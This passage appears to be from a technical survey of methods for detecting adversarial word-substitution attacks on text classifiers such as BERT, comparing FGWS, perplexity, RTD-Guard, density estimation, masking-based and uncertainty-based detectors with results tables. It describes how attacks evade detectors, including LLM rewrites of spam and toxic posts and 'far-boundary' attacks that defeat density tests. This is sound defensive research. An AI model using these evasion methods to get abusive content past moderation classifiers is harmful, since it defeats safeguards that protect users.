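The search must succeed because the original review is among those texts. Any text it finds differs from the original by at most six words, so the system's label for it is correct. Tramèr's proof holds for any measure of distance, so it applies to the number of replaced words, as long as replacing a word with a synonym of its synonym preserves the review's label.

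The search would be too slow to use in practice, because a 160-word review with 50 candidates per word allows about 84 billion ways to replace exactly three words. But the proof shows that the detector already contains enough information to recover the correct label. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to three replacements can be turned into a slow detector for six.

Limits that come from a lack of information, such as a robust classifier's need for extra training data, therefore apply to detection as well as classification, apart from the factor of two in distance. This doesn't hold for limits that come only from computing time, so detection could still be easy where robust classification is impractically slow.

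Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors for images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers knew how to build, and later tests broke many of these detectors completely. The AUCs on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark are a weaker claim because they are averages over texts produced by four known attacks, while Tramèr's theorem applies only to detectors that withstand every possible alteration within the allowed distance.

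## Signals in the text: rare words, perplexity and words out of context

Many of the substituted words in published attacks look abnormal, though a substituted word doesn't have to. For example, "smithereens" is a strange word for a film's clever bits, as is "lineage" for a politician's blood sample. A detector can look for such words without the original text. The simplest method measures how common each word is and ignores its context. Perplexity takes context into account but averages over the whole text. RTD-Guard evaluates each word separately in its context.

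### Replacing rare words with common ones

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that attacks remove with the words they insert. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, a typical removed word occurred about 1,000 times in the training reviews and a typical substitute about 80 times (both averages on a logarithmic scale).

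The attacker's search for damaging words doesn't seem to cause this drop. When the researchers replaced random words with random WordNet synonyms, the drop was larger, from about 2,000 occurrences to about 30. Most words in a text are common, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than it is, so an attack that uses a synonym list will tend to insert rarer words.

The researchers' detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), tries to undo the swap:

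1. Mark every word in the incoming text t whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a word embedding, and take the most common of them. If it is more common than the marked word, put it in.
3. Run the classifier on t and on the new version, t*. If ŷ is the label it gave t, and p is its confidence in that label, flag t when

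p(ŷ | t) − p(ŷ | t*) > γ.

The last step is there because honest writers use rare words too. Replacing a rare word with a common one should seldom change how the classifier labels a clean text, but an attacked text may be misclassified only because of that word.

In one example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive to negative, with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happened to restore the original exactly, and confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%.

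Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of clean texts in a validation set. On the test texts, it flagged 9.3% of clean reviews and 11.4% of clean sentences. The table compares FGWS's F1 scores for attacks on RoBERTa with those of Zhou and colleagues' detector, which uses BERT and needs attacked texts for training.

| Attack | Reviews: FGWS | Reviews: Zhou and colleagues | Sentences: FGWS | Sentences: Zhou and colleagues |
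|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Random words, most damaging synonym | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GeneticAttack | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PWWS | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

A simple rule based on word counts therefore did at least as well as a trained neural detector in seven of the eight comparisons. But its best scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned the frequency threshold on the attack in the second row.

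### What a frequency count gets wrong

FGWS misses substitutes that are rarer than the original word but still above its frequency threshold. In one review, GeneticAttack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", which was enough to make RoBERTa misclassify the review. "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews and "old" about 3,000 times, but 160 was above the threshold, so FGWS changed nothing and gave the review a score of zero.

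An attacker could accept only substitutes as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that this constraint substantially weakened the attacks because few candidate words remained. They left open whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

False alarms often come from names. One clean sentence describes a Tony Hawk skating video set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from negative to positive. Another false alarm came from the word embedding, which places "wholeheartedly" near "disagree", presumably because people often write the two together. FGWS changed a fan's "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" to "i disagree recommend this dvd".

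*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) later tested FGWS with fixed thresholds on several classifiers under attack by PWWS. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, FGWS was right 82% to 92% of the time in 13 of 14 combinations of classifier and dataset. The paper's figures for unaltered texts imply false-alarm rates of 8% to 24% in 11 of 12 combinations. In the remaining one, FGWS flagged 51% of clean sentences, but the classifier there was right only 56% of the time.

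With stricter false-alarm limits of 1% and 5%, Mozes and colleagues found that FGWS caught 34% to 90% of attacked reviews, depending on the attack and the limit, and 32% to 67% of attacked sentences.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that FGWS isn't meant for misspellings. FGWS will mark a random misspelling as rare, but it will seldom find any synonyms for it. Common misspellings are an exception, because word embeddings often include them. In one clean review, FGWS changed "cheesey" to "cheesy".

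### Perplexity, and how long texts hide odd words

To compute a text's perplexity, a language model reads it from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The detector flags every text whose perplexity is above some threshold and doesn't need the classifier.

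Perplexity is less sensitive to a single substitution in a longer text because it divides the total log-probability by n, the number of words. Suppose an attacker's word is 1,000 times less probable than the word it replaces, and the other words keep their probabilities. Perplexity then rises by a factor of 1000^(1/n), which is 1.54 for a 16-word sentence, 1.17 for a 44-word news item and 1.04 for a 161-word film review. Perplexity varies by far more than 4% among clean reviews, so one very strange word in a long review is very hard to detect from perplexity.

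In practice, attacks change more words in longer texts. If k words change, the factor is 1000^(k/n), so it depends on the share of words changed. TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in long reviews, which gives a factor of about 1.5. In 20-word sentences it changed three or four words, which gives a factor of roughly three to four. Real substitutions also make the words after them less predictable, which this calculation leaves out.

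The results in Zhu and colleagues' paper on RTD-Guard fit this pattern for TextFooler. They used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to score texts from the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues. The AUC for TextFooler was 0.89 on news items, but 0.77 on restaurant reviews and 0.75 on film reviews, which are more than three times as long. For BAE, it was between 0.65 and 0.67 on all three. BAE takes its substitutes from a language model, so both short and long texts may contain few very improbable words.

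One remedy is to compute perplexity over short windows. In an 11-word window, the word from the example above nearly doubles the perplexity, however long the rest of the text is. Attackers can use short windows too. Mozes and colleagues' version of GeneticAttack checks candidate substitutes by computing the perplexity of the text from five words before the change to five words after it. But a defender, unlike the attacker, doesn't know where the new word is and has to check every window. In a clean review, the window with the highest perplexity may just contain an actor's name.

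Measuring perplexity in short windows didn't help against fluent rewriting by language models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, rewrite spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false political claims until a classifier accepted them. They set the perplexity threshold to flag at most 1% of clean texts. Ordinary perplexity missed 77% to 100% of the rewrites, and perplexity in five-token windows missed 98% to 100%. Flagging 1% of texts at random would miss 99%, so the windowed version did about as well as chance. The attacks rewrote whole messages, so no single odd word stood out within a window.

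### Finding the words that don't belong

RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA, a language model from 2020 whose training resembles the detector's task. ELECTRA consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator receives a text with about 15% of its word pieces hidden and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. It might turn "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack" into "Skip the book and buy the soundtrack". The discriminator receives the filled-in text and estimates, for each word piece, the probability that the generator replaced it.

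During training, the discriminator's loss is the sum, over all the pieces, of −ln(the probability it gave to the right answer). If the generator guesses the original word, the right answer for that piece is "original". To get a low loss, the discriminator therefore has to find words that fit their surroundings less well than the original would have, rather than every gap the generator filled. It can use the words on both sides to judge the fit.

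Zhu and colleagues use the finished discriminator without any further training, and their method needs no attacked texts:

1. Run the discriminator on the incoming text t and take the five word pieces that it rates most likely to be replacements.
2. Mask them, which means putting a neutral placeholder in each position, to get tₘ.
3. Run the classifier on both versions and compute S = (p(ŷ | t) − p(ŷ | tₘ))².
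4. Flag the text if S is above a threshold, by default 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 points in confidence.

One news item reports that an email scam targeted the head of a police fraud squad. BERT correctly classified it as science and technology with 97% confidence. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT switched to world news with 54% confidence. The discriminator flagged "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with "chief" in "police chief", which the attacker hadn't changed. When these were masked, BERT switched back to science and technology with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news had therefore fallen from 54% to at most 4%, so S was at least 0.50² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

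The discriminator doesn't have to find every altered word. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, the attacker changed eleven words, turning "individual time trial" into "capita time experiments" and "Wednesday" into "Domingos". The discriminator masked five of the altered words, missed the other six, and masked no unaltered words. This was enough to change BERT's classification from science and technology (63%) back to sports (98%).

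How the detector treats the suspicious words also makes little difference. On news items attacked by BAE, the AUC was 0.978 when it masked the words, 0.973 when it replaced them with a symbol for unknown words, 0.965 when it deleted them and 0.967 when a language model filled the gaps.

The procedure is fast because it needs only two queries to the classifier. It took 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 78 for FGWS and 123 for perplexity. A major limitation is that an English discriminator can't be relied on for other languages, so each language needs its own.

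### Odd words and important words

Another detector, GradMask, also masks words and measures the change in the classifier's confidence, but it chooses the words by gradients, which show how strongly each word affects the classifier's current answer. The chosen words often include the attacker's substitutions if the text was attacked, and are the words that carry the meaning if it wasn't.

In the last section's invented review, "A superb film despite a slow start", removing "superb" lowered the classifier's positive rating from 85% to 30%. A detector that masked the most important word would compute S = 0.55² ≈ 0.30 and flag this clean review at RTD-Guard's threshold. But "superb" fits the sentence, so ELECTRA's discriminator is unlikely to select it. It is more likely to select a name or a rare term, which the classifier seldom depends on in a film review.

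Zhu and colleagues found this difference when they varied the number of masked words. As the number rose, GradMask's F1 score fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's score stayed level or improved. RTD-Guard therefore has an advantage against attacks that change many words, since it can mask several suspicious words without damaging the meaning of a clean text.

In the main comparison, however, GradMask ran with its best settings, masking one word in most cases and two for TF-adjusted. The gap was then modest. On news items, GradMask's AUCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.96, while RTD-Guard's were all about 0.98. On restaurant reviews, their AUCs differed by at most 0.013. RTD-Guard's choice of which words to mask therefore improves on a method that already works well.

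RTD-Guard scores about as high on news topics as on reviews, even though masking a name in a clean news item could lower the classifier's confidence a good deal. A cyclist's name, for example, can be the clearest sign that an item is about sports. The scores may be similar because a news item usually contains several other words that reveal its topic.

### What happens as the substitutions improve

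The AUCs on news items show how much the three detectors depend on the quality of the attack.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| FGWS | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.716 | 0.729 |
| RTD-Guard | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.975 |

Perplexity and FGWS do much worse on BAE and TF-adjusted than on the other two attacks, which supports the claim that careful word substitutions are hard to detect. The two attacks are careful in different ways, since BAE chooses words that fit the sentence and TF-adjusted often uses other forms of the original word. Both often substitute common words, which is probably why FGWS misses them, since it relies on word frequency.

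The AUC understates how much better FGWS would work than perplexity in practice. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 65% of BAE's attacks, while perplexity caught 23%. FGWS scores every text in which it finds nothing to replace as zero, so it can't rank those texts against one another. That lowers its AUC but doesn't matter to a service that has already chosen a threshold.

RTD-Guard's AUC fell by less than 0.01 from TextFooler to TF-adjusted, and the detector caught at least 97% of the examples from each attack at the same false positive rate. The claim that detection is difficult therefore holds for simple tests of the wording but not for every detector.

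The TF-adjusted attack succeeds on few texts, and BERT may already have been unsure about many of them. If so, masking almost any five words might change its answer. GradMask chooses which words to mask quite differently from RTD-Guard, yet it caught 99% of TF-adjusted's attacks on news items, against RTD-Guard's 100%. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the classifier's uncertainty rather than from the substituted word. Masking five random words as a control would show how much, as would a test using clean texts that BERT classified with equally low confidence.

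### Whether ELECTRA's training gives it an advantage

Zhu and colleagues attribute RTD-Guard's success to the similarity between ELECTRA's training and the attacks. Both replace words with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator has already been trained extensively to detect such replacements.

BAE most closely resembles ELECTRA's generator, since it masks a word and has BERT fill the gap in almost exactly the same way. TextFooler takes its substitutes from a word embedding, and PWWS takes them from WordNet. The scores on those two attacks may be high simply because words like "leiter" and "odoriferous" are easy to spot.

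Zhu and colleagues tested discriminators with 14 million, 110 million and 335 million parameters. On news items, the smallest reached an AUC of 0.977 against TextFooler and 0.952 against BAE, while the largest reached 0.984 and 0.978. BAE's substitutions were thus harder for the small model to detect than TextFooler's, even though they are the most like its training examples. This suggests that resemblance to the training examples isn't enough, and that the discriminator must also model English well.

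One could test directly whether ELECTRA's special training explains the good results by replacing the discriminator with an ordinary language model. The model would pick the five least probable words in context, and the rest of the procedure would still mask them and measure the change in confidence. If this worked just as well, the good results would come from judging words one at a time and checking whether the classifier depends on them, neither of which plain perplexity does.

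Another useful test would use substitutions that ELECTRA's generator rarely produces. The generator's guesses fit the sentence but needn't keep its meaning, so "book" is as good a replacement for "film" as "movie" is. A careful person would mostly offer "movie", as would a large language model that lists synonyms for a word in its context, as in LLM-Attack. All four attacks in the table date from 2019 or 2020 and often use words that neither would offer. If RTD-Guard's score fell sharply on these better synonyms, it would show that the method depends on the attacker choosing words that don't quite fit.

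### Asking a large language model

A large language model can judge a whole text at once, including its grammar, logic and tone. *ZDDR* combines a large language model's rating of the text's syntax with the text's probability, on the grounds that attacks usually make sentences less fluent. If the text looks attacked, the language model rephrases it.

Sultana and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to look for subtle, intentional changes meant to manipulate a model's output, and to answer yes or no. They tested the models on spam, abuse and false claims that their own attacks had rewritten, along with the originals. The models missed 92% to 100% of the rewritten texts and flagged up to 32% of the originals.

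In 19 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the models flagged a larger share of the originals than of the rewrites. GPT-4o, for example, flagged 26% of the original toxic comments in one dataset and 4% of the rewritten ones. The models probably treated offensive language as a sign of manipulation, and the rewriting removed much of that language, in one case changing "this bitch" to "this person".

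This is a harder test than detecting single-word substitutions, and it is partly unfair. A tweet that rates "this person" as a 6 out of 10 contains no sign that it was rewritten from something worse. Many of the rewrites were also less abusive than the originals, so it is debatable whether the classifier was wrong to accept them. The experiment does show that asking a general-purpose model a yes-or-no question can produce many false alarms on human writing, especially when the writing is unpleasant.

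Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, gave the model more guidance. Their prompt has DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons in writing before it answers, check for odd characters, odd words, odd sentence structure and shifts in meaning. The model then decides whether the text is adversarial, repairs it and explains what it changed. They tested the repair against PromptAttack, which uses a language model to alter letters, words or whole sentences, with GPT-3.5 as the target. The repair reduced the attack's success rate from 56% to 41% on single sentences from film reviews, and from 39% to 30% on full reviews.

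A spell-checker could not have made some of the repairs. One altered review praises a "sad, and touching movie" at length and then ends with "I hate the movie", which contradicts the praise. The model changed "hate" to "love". In another text, it changed "long term gaol" to "long term goal", although "gaol" is a real word, an old spelling of "jail".

The explanation for "gaol" is less convincing. It describes the word as an intentional misspelling, probably meant to get past keyword filters, and wrongly as a homophone of "goal". Anyone typing quickly could make the same slip. A model instructed to look for attacks may flag every typo as an attack, and Guan and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate on clean text, which would show whether this happens. In their examples, the model also capitalises names and tidies punctuation that the attacker hadn't changed, so counting every edited text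 as an attack would cause more false alarms.

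## Signals in the classifier: feature density and reactions to masking

RTD-Guard looks for odd words first and runs the classifier afterwards. Other detectors start with the classifier, and some never check for odd wording. These detectors can catch a text that reads normally, because readers and classifiers respond to words differently. For example, replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films" in a review changed BERT's classification, though few readers would care about the difference.

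BERT converts each text into 768 numbers, called features, and a simple last step uses them to pick the label. Positive reviews tend to cluster in one area of the feature space and negative reviews in another, with a boundary in between. To change a review's label, an attack only has to move it across the boundary, not into the cluster on the other side. The altered review may therefore land where there are few clean texts, or so near the boundary that one more small change would move it back.

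*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* calls the first possibility the off-manifold conjecture, where the manifold is the region that normal texts occupy. The conjecture describes only a tendency for adversarial texts to fall outside this region, since an attacker could deliberately aim for it.

### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues built robust density estimation (RDE), a detector that measures how unusual a text's features are. It needs some of the classifier's training texts but no attacked ones.

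1. Run the training texts through the classifier and collect their features. The probability of a feature list is much easier to model than the probability of a raw text.
2. Reduce each list from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the patterns in which the texts vary most.
3. For each class, fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), leaving out the outliers.
4. For a new text with predicted label ŷ, compute how probable its reduced features z are under that class's Gaussian, and flag the text if the result is low:

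ln p(z | ŷ) = −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − ½ ln det Σ + constant.

Here μ is the centre of the class, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the class spreads in each direction. Suppose positive reviews centre on the point (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. A review at (5, 0) is two units from the centre, and a review at (3, 1) is one unit away. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distances are (2/1)² = 4 and (1/0.2)² = 25, so the review at (3, 1) is more unusual even though it is nearer the centre.

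The second step, kernel PCA, matters because distance is measured in standard deviations. Many of the 768 features nearly duplicate one another, so the training texts hardly vary in some directions. Yoo and colleagues found variances of about 10⁻¹², which means a standard deviation of about one millionth. If the estimated centre is off by 0.001 in such a direction, that is an error of 1,000 standard deviations, which adds a million to the squared distance. Kernel PCA discards most of these directions. Unlike ordinary PCA, it can also follow curved patterns, which raised the AUC for TextFooler on IMDB from 0.952 to 0.968 before any outlier removal.

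The third step reduces the influence of training texts that lie far from the rest of their class, or even among the texts of another class. These outliers pull the estimated centre towards themselves and inflate the spread, which makes attacked texts look less unusual. RDE therefore searches for a subset of slightly more than half the training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant grows with the volume of the ellipsoid that encloses the data, so this subset is the most compact.

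The table gives AUCs for attacks on BERT. The plain Gaussian uses all the features and all the training texts.

| Attack | IMDB: plain Gaussian | IMDB: RDE | SST-2: plain Gaussian | SST-2: RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
| PWWS | 0.924 | 0.952 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| BAE | 0.937 | 0.969 | 0.768 | 0.810 |
| TF-adjusted | 0.953 | 0.987 | – | – |

The extra steps matter most on Yelp, where they raised the AUC for TextFooler from 0.665 to 0.964. On long reviews, RDE easily detected the careful attacks that word counts and perplexity miss. TF-adjusted, which has the strictest constraints, was the easiest to detect, probably because it succeeds mainly on reviews that BERT was already unsure about.

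### Why single sentences are harder

RDE did much worse on SST-2's single sentences than on IMDB's reviews. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 97% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB but 66% on SST-2. For BAE, the share fell from 94% to 48%. Yoo and colleagues suggest the shorter length is responsible but don't test this.

Some of the missed sentences may not be adversarial examples. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, asked crowdworkers to label attacked texts that the paper's detector had caught or missed. For SST-2 sentences altered by BAE, the workers chose the opposite of the original label for 60% of those the detector missed and 14% of those it caught. In one missed sentence, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". A classifier that labels this sentence negative is right, and the sentence's features should lie among those of genuine negative reviews, where a density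 test finds nothing unusual.

Yin and colleagues write that more than half of BAE's SST-2 examples had changed their label, but their figures show this only for the examples the detector missed. The detector caught 46% of the examples, so the overall share would be a little under 40%. Even that share makes BAE look much harder to detect than it would if every example were valid. The same pattern appeared on Yelp, where workers reversed the label of 43% of the missed BAE texts and 23% of the caught ones.

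### Removing one word at a time

Another kind of detector changes the text and watches how the classifier reacts. Mosca and colleagues hide each word in turn and record the classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If y* is the label of the full text, and x∖i is the text with word i hidden, the reaction to that word is

WDR(i) = f(x∖i) for y* − the highest f(x∖i) for any other label.

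Word-level differential reaction (WDR) measures how far the originally predicted class leads the strongest other class when a word is hidden. A negative value means that hiding the word changes the label.

The table shows the leads for the review in which an attack changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", causing the classifier to label it positive.

| Word hidden | Lead in the original | Lead in the attacked text |
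|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Hiding either of the attacker's words restores the negative label, while hiding "worst" in the original only halves the lead. But words the attacker didn't change also matter far more in the attacked version, where hiding "absolutely" reduces the lead by 3.23, compared with 0.03 in the original.

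Mosca and colleagues sort each text's values and pass them to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The trees therefore receive the sizes of the reactions, but not which words caused them. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 clean IMDB reviews and 1,500 altered by PWWS to attack DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its F1 score was 0.92 on PWWS and, without retraining, 0.94 on TextFooler and 0.88 on BAE.

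On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the scores fell to 0.74 for PWWS and 0.69 for BAE. The detector still caught 82% of BAE's attacks there, which implies that it also flagged roughly four in ten clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that the classification of a short review often depends on one or two words, as it does for an attacked text.

Hiding one word at a time can also miss substitutions when either of two is enough to keep the wrong label, because hiding just one changes little. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. A 100-word text has about 10³⁰ subsets, so programs approximate the average.

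Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, trained detectors on Shapley values to catch PWWS attacks on an older neural network. Their best F1 scores were 0.96 on IMDB and 0.77 on SST-2. The drop on SST-2's single sentences is similar to the drop seen with simple deletion, but the target classifier was different, so these results don't show whether Shapley values work better than deletion.

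### Choosing words by gradient

Hiding each word of a long review in turn takes many runs of the classifier. GradMask avoids most of these runs by hiding only the words with the largest gradients.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* adds a step, on the grounds that a text with a gap in it isn't a normal text either. Its first version, MLMD, hides each word in turn, has a language model fill the gap with its k most likely words, and classifies every filled-in version. The suspicion score for a text of n words is

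S = (number of filled-in versions whose label differs from the original prediction) / (n × k).

If the conjecture holds, filling the gaps moves an attacked text back among normal texts, where the classifier labels it correctly. A clean text is already there and should keep its label. The method is probably weakest on short clean reviews that depend on one word, because the model that fills the gaps may replace "good" with "bad".

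MLMD runs the classifier n × k times for a text of n words with k fillers per gap, which is 1,600 times for a 160-word review with ten fillers. The improved version, GradMLMD, can use fewer runs because most words in a text contribute nothing to the score, so it skips those with small gradients. The paper reports that GradMLMD detects attacks about as well as MLMD or better.

### Replacing most of the words at random

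In a preliminary test on news items attacked by TextFooler, Wang and colleagues hid 40% of the words at random rather than trying to find the attacker's words. This restored the correct label in about half of the attacked items, while accuracy on clean items stayed above 90%. On average, 60% of the attacker's substitutions were still in place. The researchers conclude that the substitutions work only in combination, so removing a few can undo the attack.

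Their detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote, replaces words with synonyms instead of hiding them, which preserves more of the meaning:

1. Make 25 copies of the incoming text. In each, replace a random 60% of the words (80% for IMDB reviews) with random synonyms from WordNet or a counter-fitted embedding, leaving out the most common words.
2. Classify every copy and add up the logits for each label.
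3. Flag the text if the label with the highest total differs from the label of the incoming text.

The copies can be in much worse English than the attacked text. A word-based network classified an attacked news item about a security weakness in web browsers as world news, with 54% confidence. One copy contained the phrase "security flaw that blue users at risk", and two others changed "searches" to "look" and "explore". Together, the copies still produced the correct label, science and technology, with 94% confidence. Bad synonyms chosen at random shift the prediction in different directions and mostly cancel out, whereas the attacker chose each bad synonym because it shifted the prediction towards the same wrong label.

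The F1 score, averaged over five attacks, was between 0.90 and 0.97 for every combination of three datasets and three classifiers. The system outputs the voted label when it flags a text, and its accuracy on clean texts stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the undefended classifier's. This accuracy doesn't show the false positive rate, because voting may have corrected the labels of some wrongly flagged texts.

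### Whether the instability belongs to the words or the text

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* measures the reaction inside the classifier, before it produces a label. Let e be the average of the vectors that the last layer produces for the pieces of a text, and eₖ the same average after hiding word k. The sensitivity to word k is the cosine distance

sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖),

which is 0 if hiding the word leaves the direction of the vector unchanged. GPS ranks the words, usually by gradient, and computes sₖ for the top 20. It then passes the sensitivities and the importance scores, in the order of the text, to a small neural network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts.

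In the paper's example, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". The sensitivity to "awful" was 0.014, and the sensitivity to "terrible" was 0.028. The averages over all experiments happen to be the same, 0.014 for clean texts and 0.028 for attacked ones. The experiments covered three datasets, two classifiers and three attacks, one of which used misspellings.

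Hiding 20 random words gave almost the same contrast, with an average sensitivity of 0.013 for clean texts and 0.026 for attacked ones. The average ratio between attacked and clean texts was 1.88 with random words and 1.93 with words ranked by gradient. If only the substituted words were unusually sensitive, the gradient ranking should give a much larger contrast than random selection. In a 152-word restaurant review with six substitutions, 20 random words would include fewer than one substituted word on average. The gradient ranking found over 80% of the altered words in such lightly attacked reviews, so its top 20 would include about five. The average sensitivity should then rise about six times as much under the gradient ranking, but it rose by 0.014, compared with 0.013 for random words.

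So most of the extra sensitivity seems to be spread over the whole text, as it was in the "tough trash" review. Choosing words by gradient still helped detection. Across the 12 combinations that involve word substitution, GPS was right 86% of the time on average, compared with 75% when it chose words at random. Some of that advantage may come from the importance scores, which the neural network also receives. In the random version, every chosen word has the same score, so the network can't tell which words matter more.

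The benefit of finding the altered words also varied by dataset. The paper compared four ways of choosing words. How well each one ranked the altered words correlated strongly with detection accuracy on news items (0.90) and restaurant reviews (0.72), but on IMDB film reviews the correlation was 0.26 and not significant. The paper summarizes GPS's accuracy as over 85%, but for BERT-Attack the six results with gradients ranged from 76% to 87%.

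### Attacks that don't stop at the boundary

Whole-text instability may simply arise because TextFooler and PWWS stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves each successful example one word away from a correctly classified text. Zhu et al. and the GPS paper both rely on attacked texts lying near the decision boundary, but an attacker can keep substituting words after crossing it.

Yin and colleagues made TextFooler, BAE and two misspelling attacks continue until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label (70% on a dataset of sentence pairs). They call the results far-boundary examples. The extra condition hindered TextFooler very little. Its success rate against BERT fell from 95.1% to 94.8% on SST-2, from 93.8% to 93.7% on Yelp and from 81.4% to 77.4% on news, and the number of queries rose by 4% to 14%.

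People rated far-boundary attacks almost as highly as ordinary attacks for preserving meaning, at 3.90 versus 3.96 on SST-2. Some individual changes are worse than these ratings suggest. In a news item about Cisco, the ordinary attack changed "company" to "firm", which left the story intact, while the far-boundary attack changed an investment "over the next five years" to one over five decades.

The table shows the share of TextFooler's attacks on BERT that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%. "Confidence" flags the texts BERT classifies with the lowest confidence.

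| Detector | SST-2: ordinary | SST-2: far | News: ordinary | News: far | Yelp: ordinary | Yelp: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| FGWS | 62.9% | 61.8% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 67.1% | 72.2% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 78.7% | 72.8% |

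On ordinary attacks, the confidence rule did about as well as RDE. This suggests that much of what RDE detects is the classifier's uncertainty, which can be read from its output without fitting a Gaussian. When the attacks continued, RDE caught half as many or fewer on SST-2 and Yelp. An exception was BAE on Yelp, where it caught 65% of the ordinary attacks and 66% of those that continued.

Yin and colleagues unfairly describe RDE as worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples because its F1 score fell below 0.50. Random flagging reaches an F1 of 0.50 only if it flags half the clean texts. At a false positive rate of 10%, random flagging would catch 10% of attacks and score 0.17, while RDE scored about 0.45 on SST-2 and Yelp.

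Yoo and colleagues had run a similar test on IMDB, also with a 90% threshold, and reported a milder effect. RDE's AUC for TextFooler fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa. Yin and colleagues consider the problem more severe, but their AUCs fell by similar amounts, between 0.045 and 0.069. The catch rate at a 10% false positive rate, which is the figure that matters to a service with a fixed threshold, fell much further.

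Replacing extra words to escape a density test makes an attack somewhat easier to detect from its wording. Perplexity caught more far-boundary attacks than ordinary ones on all three datasets, and it also did better on them in Yoo and colleagues' test.

### Measuring uncertainty in two ways

ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, looks for doubt that the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal. Its first measure, model uncertainty, uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training. ADDMU leaves it on, runs the same text ten times and computes how much the probabilities vary:

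MU(x) = the variance of each label's probability over the runs, averaged over the labels.

For its second measure, data uncertainty, ADDMU keeps the network fixed and makes 100 copies of the text. It hides each word with probability 10% in a quarter of the copies, and 20%, 30% or 40% in the other quarters. If p(ŷ | xᵢ) is the confidence in the original prediction for copy i, then

DU(x) = (1/100) × Σ (1 − p(ŷ | xᵢ)).

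ADDMU finds the fraction of clean training texts that have at least as much model uncertainty as the incoming text, and the fraction that have at least as much data uncertainty, then multiplies the two. If the fractions are 5% and 4%, the product is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The lower the product, the more suspicious the text.

The second measure hides words at random, so its results help show where the instability lies. On its own, it caught 97% of far-boundary TextFooler attacks on news, 70% on Yelp and 55% on SST-2. So these texts remain unstable as a whole even when the classifier is at least 90% confident. On ordinary news attacks, it caught 99%, about as many as RTD-Guard. RTD-Guard hides only the five words that look most out of place, and it needs one altered copy of the text instead of 100.

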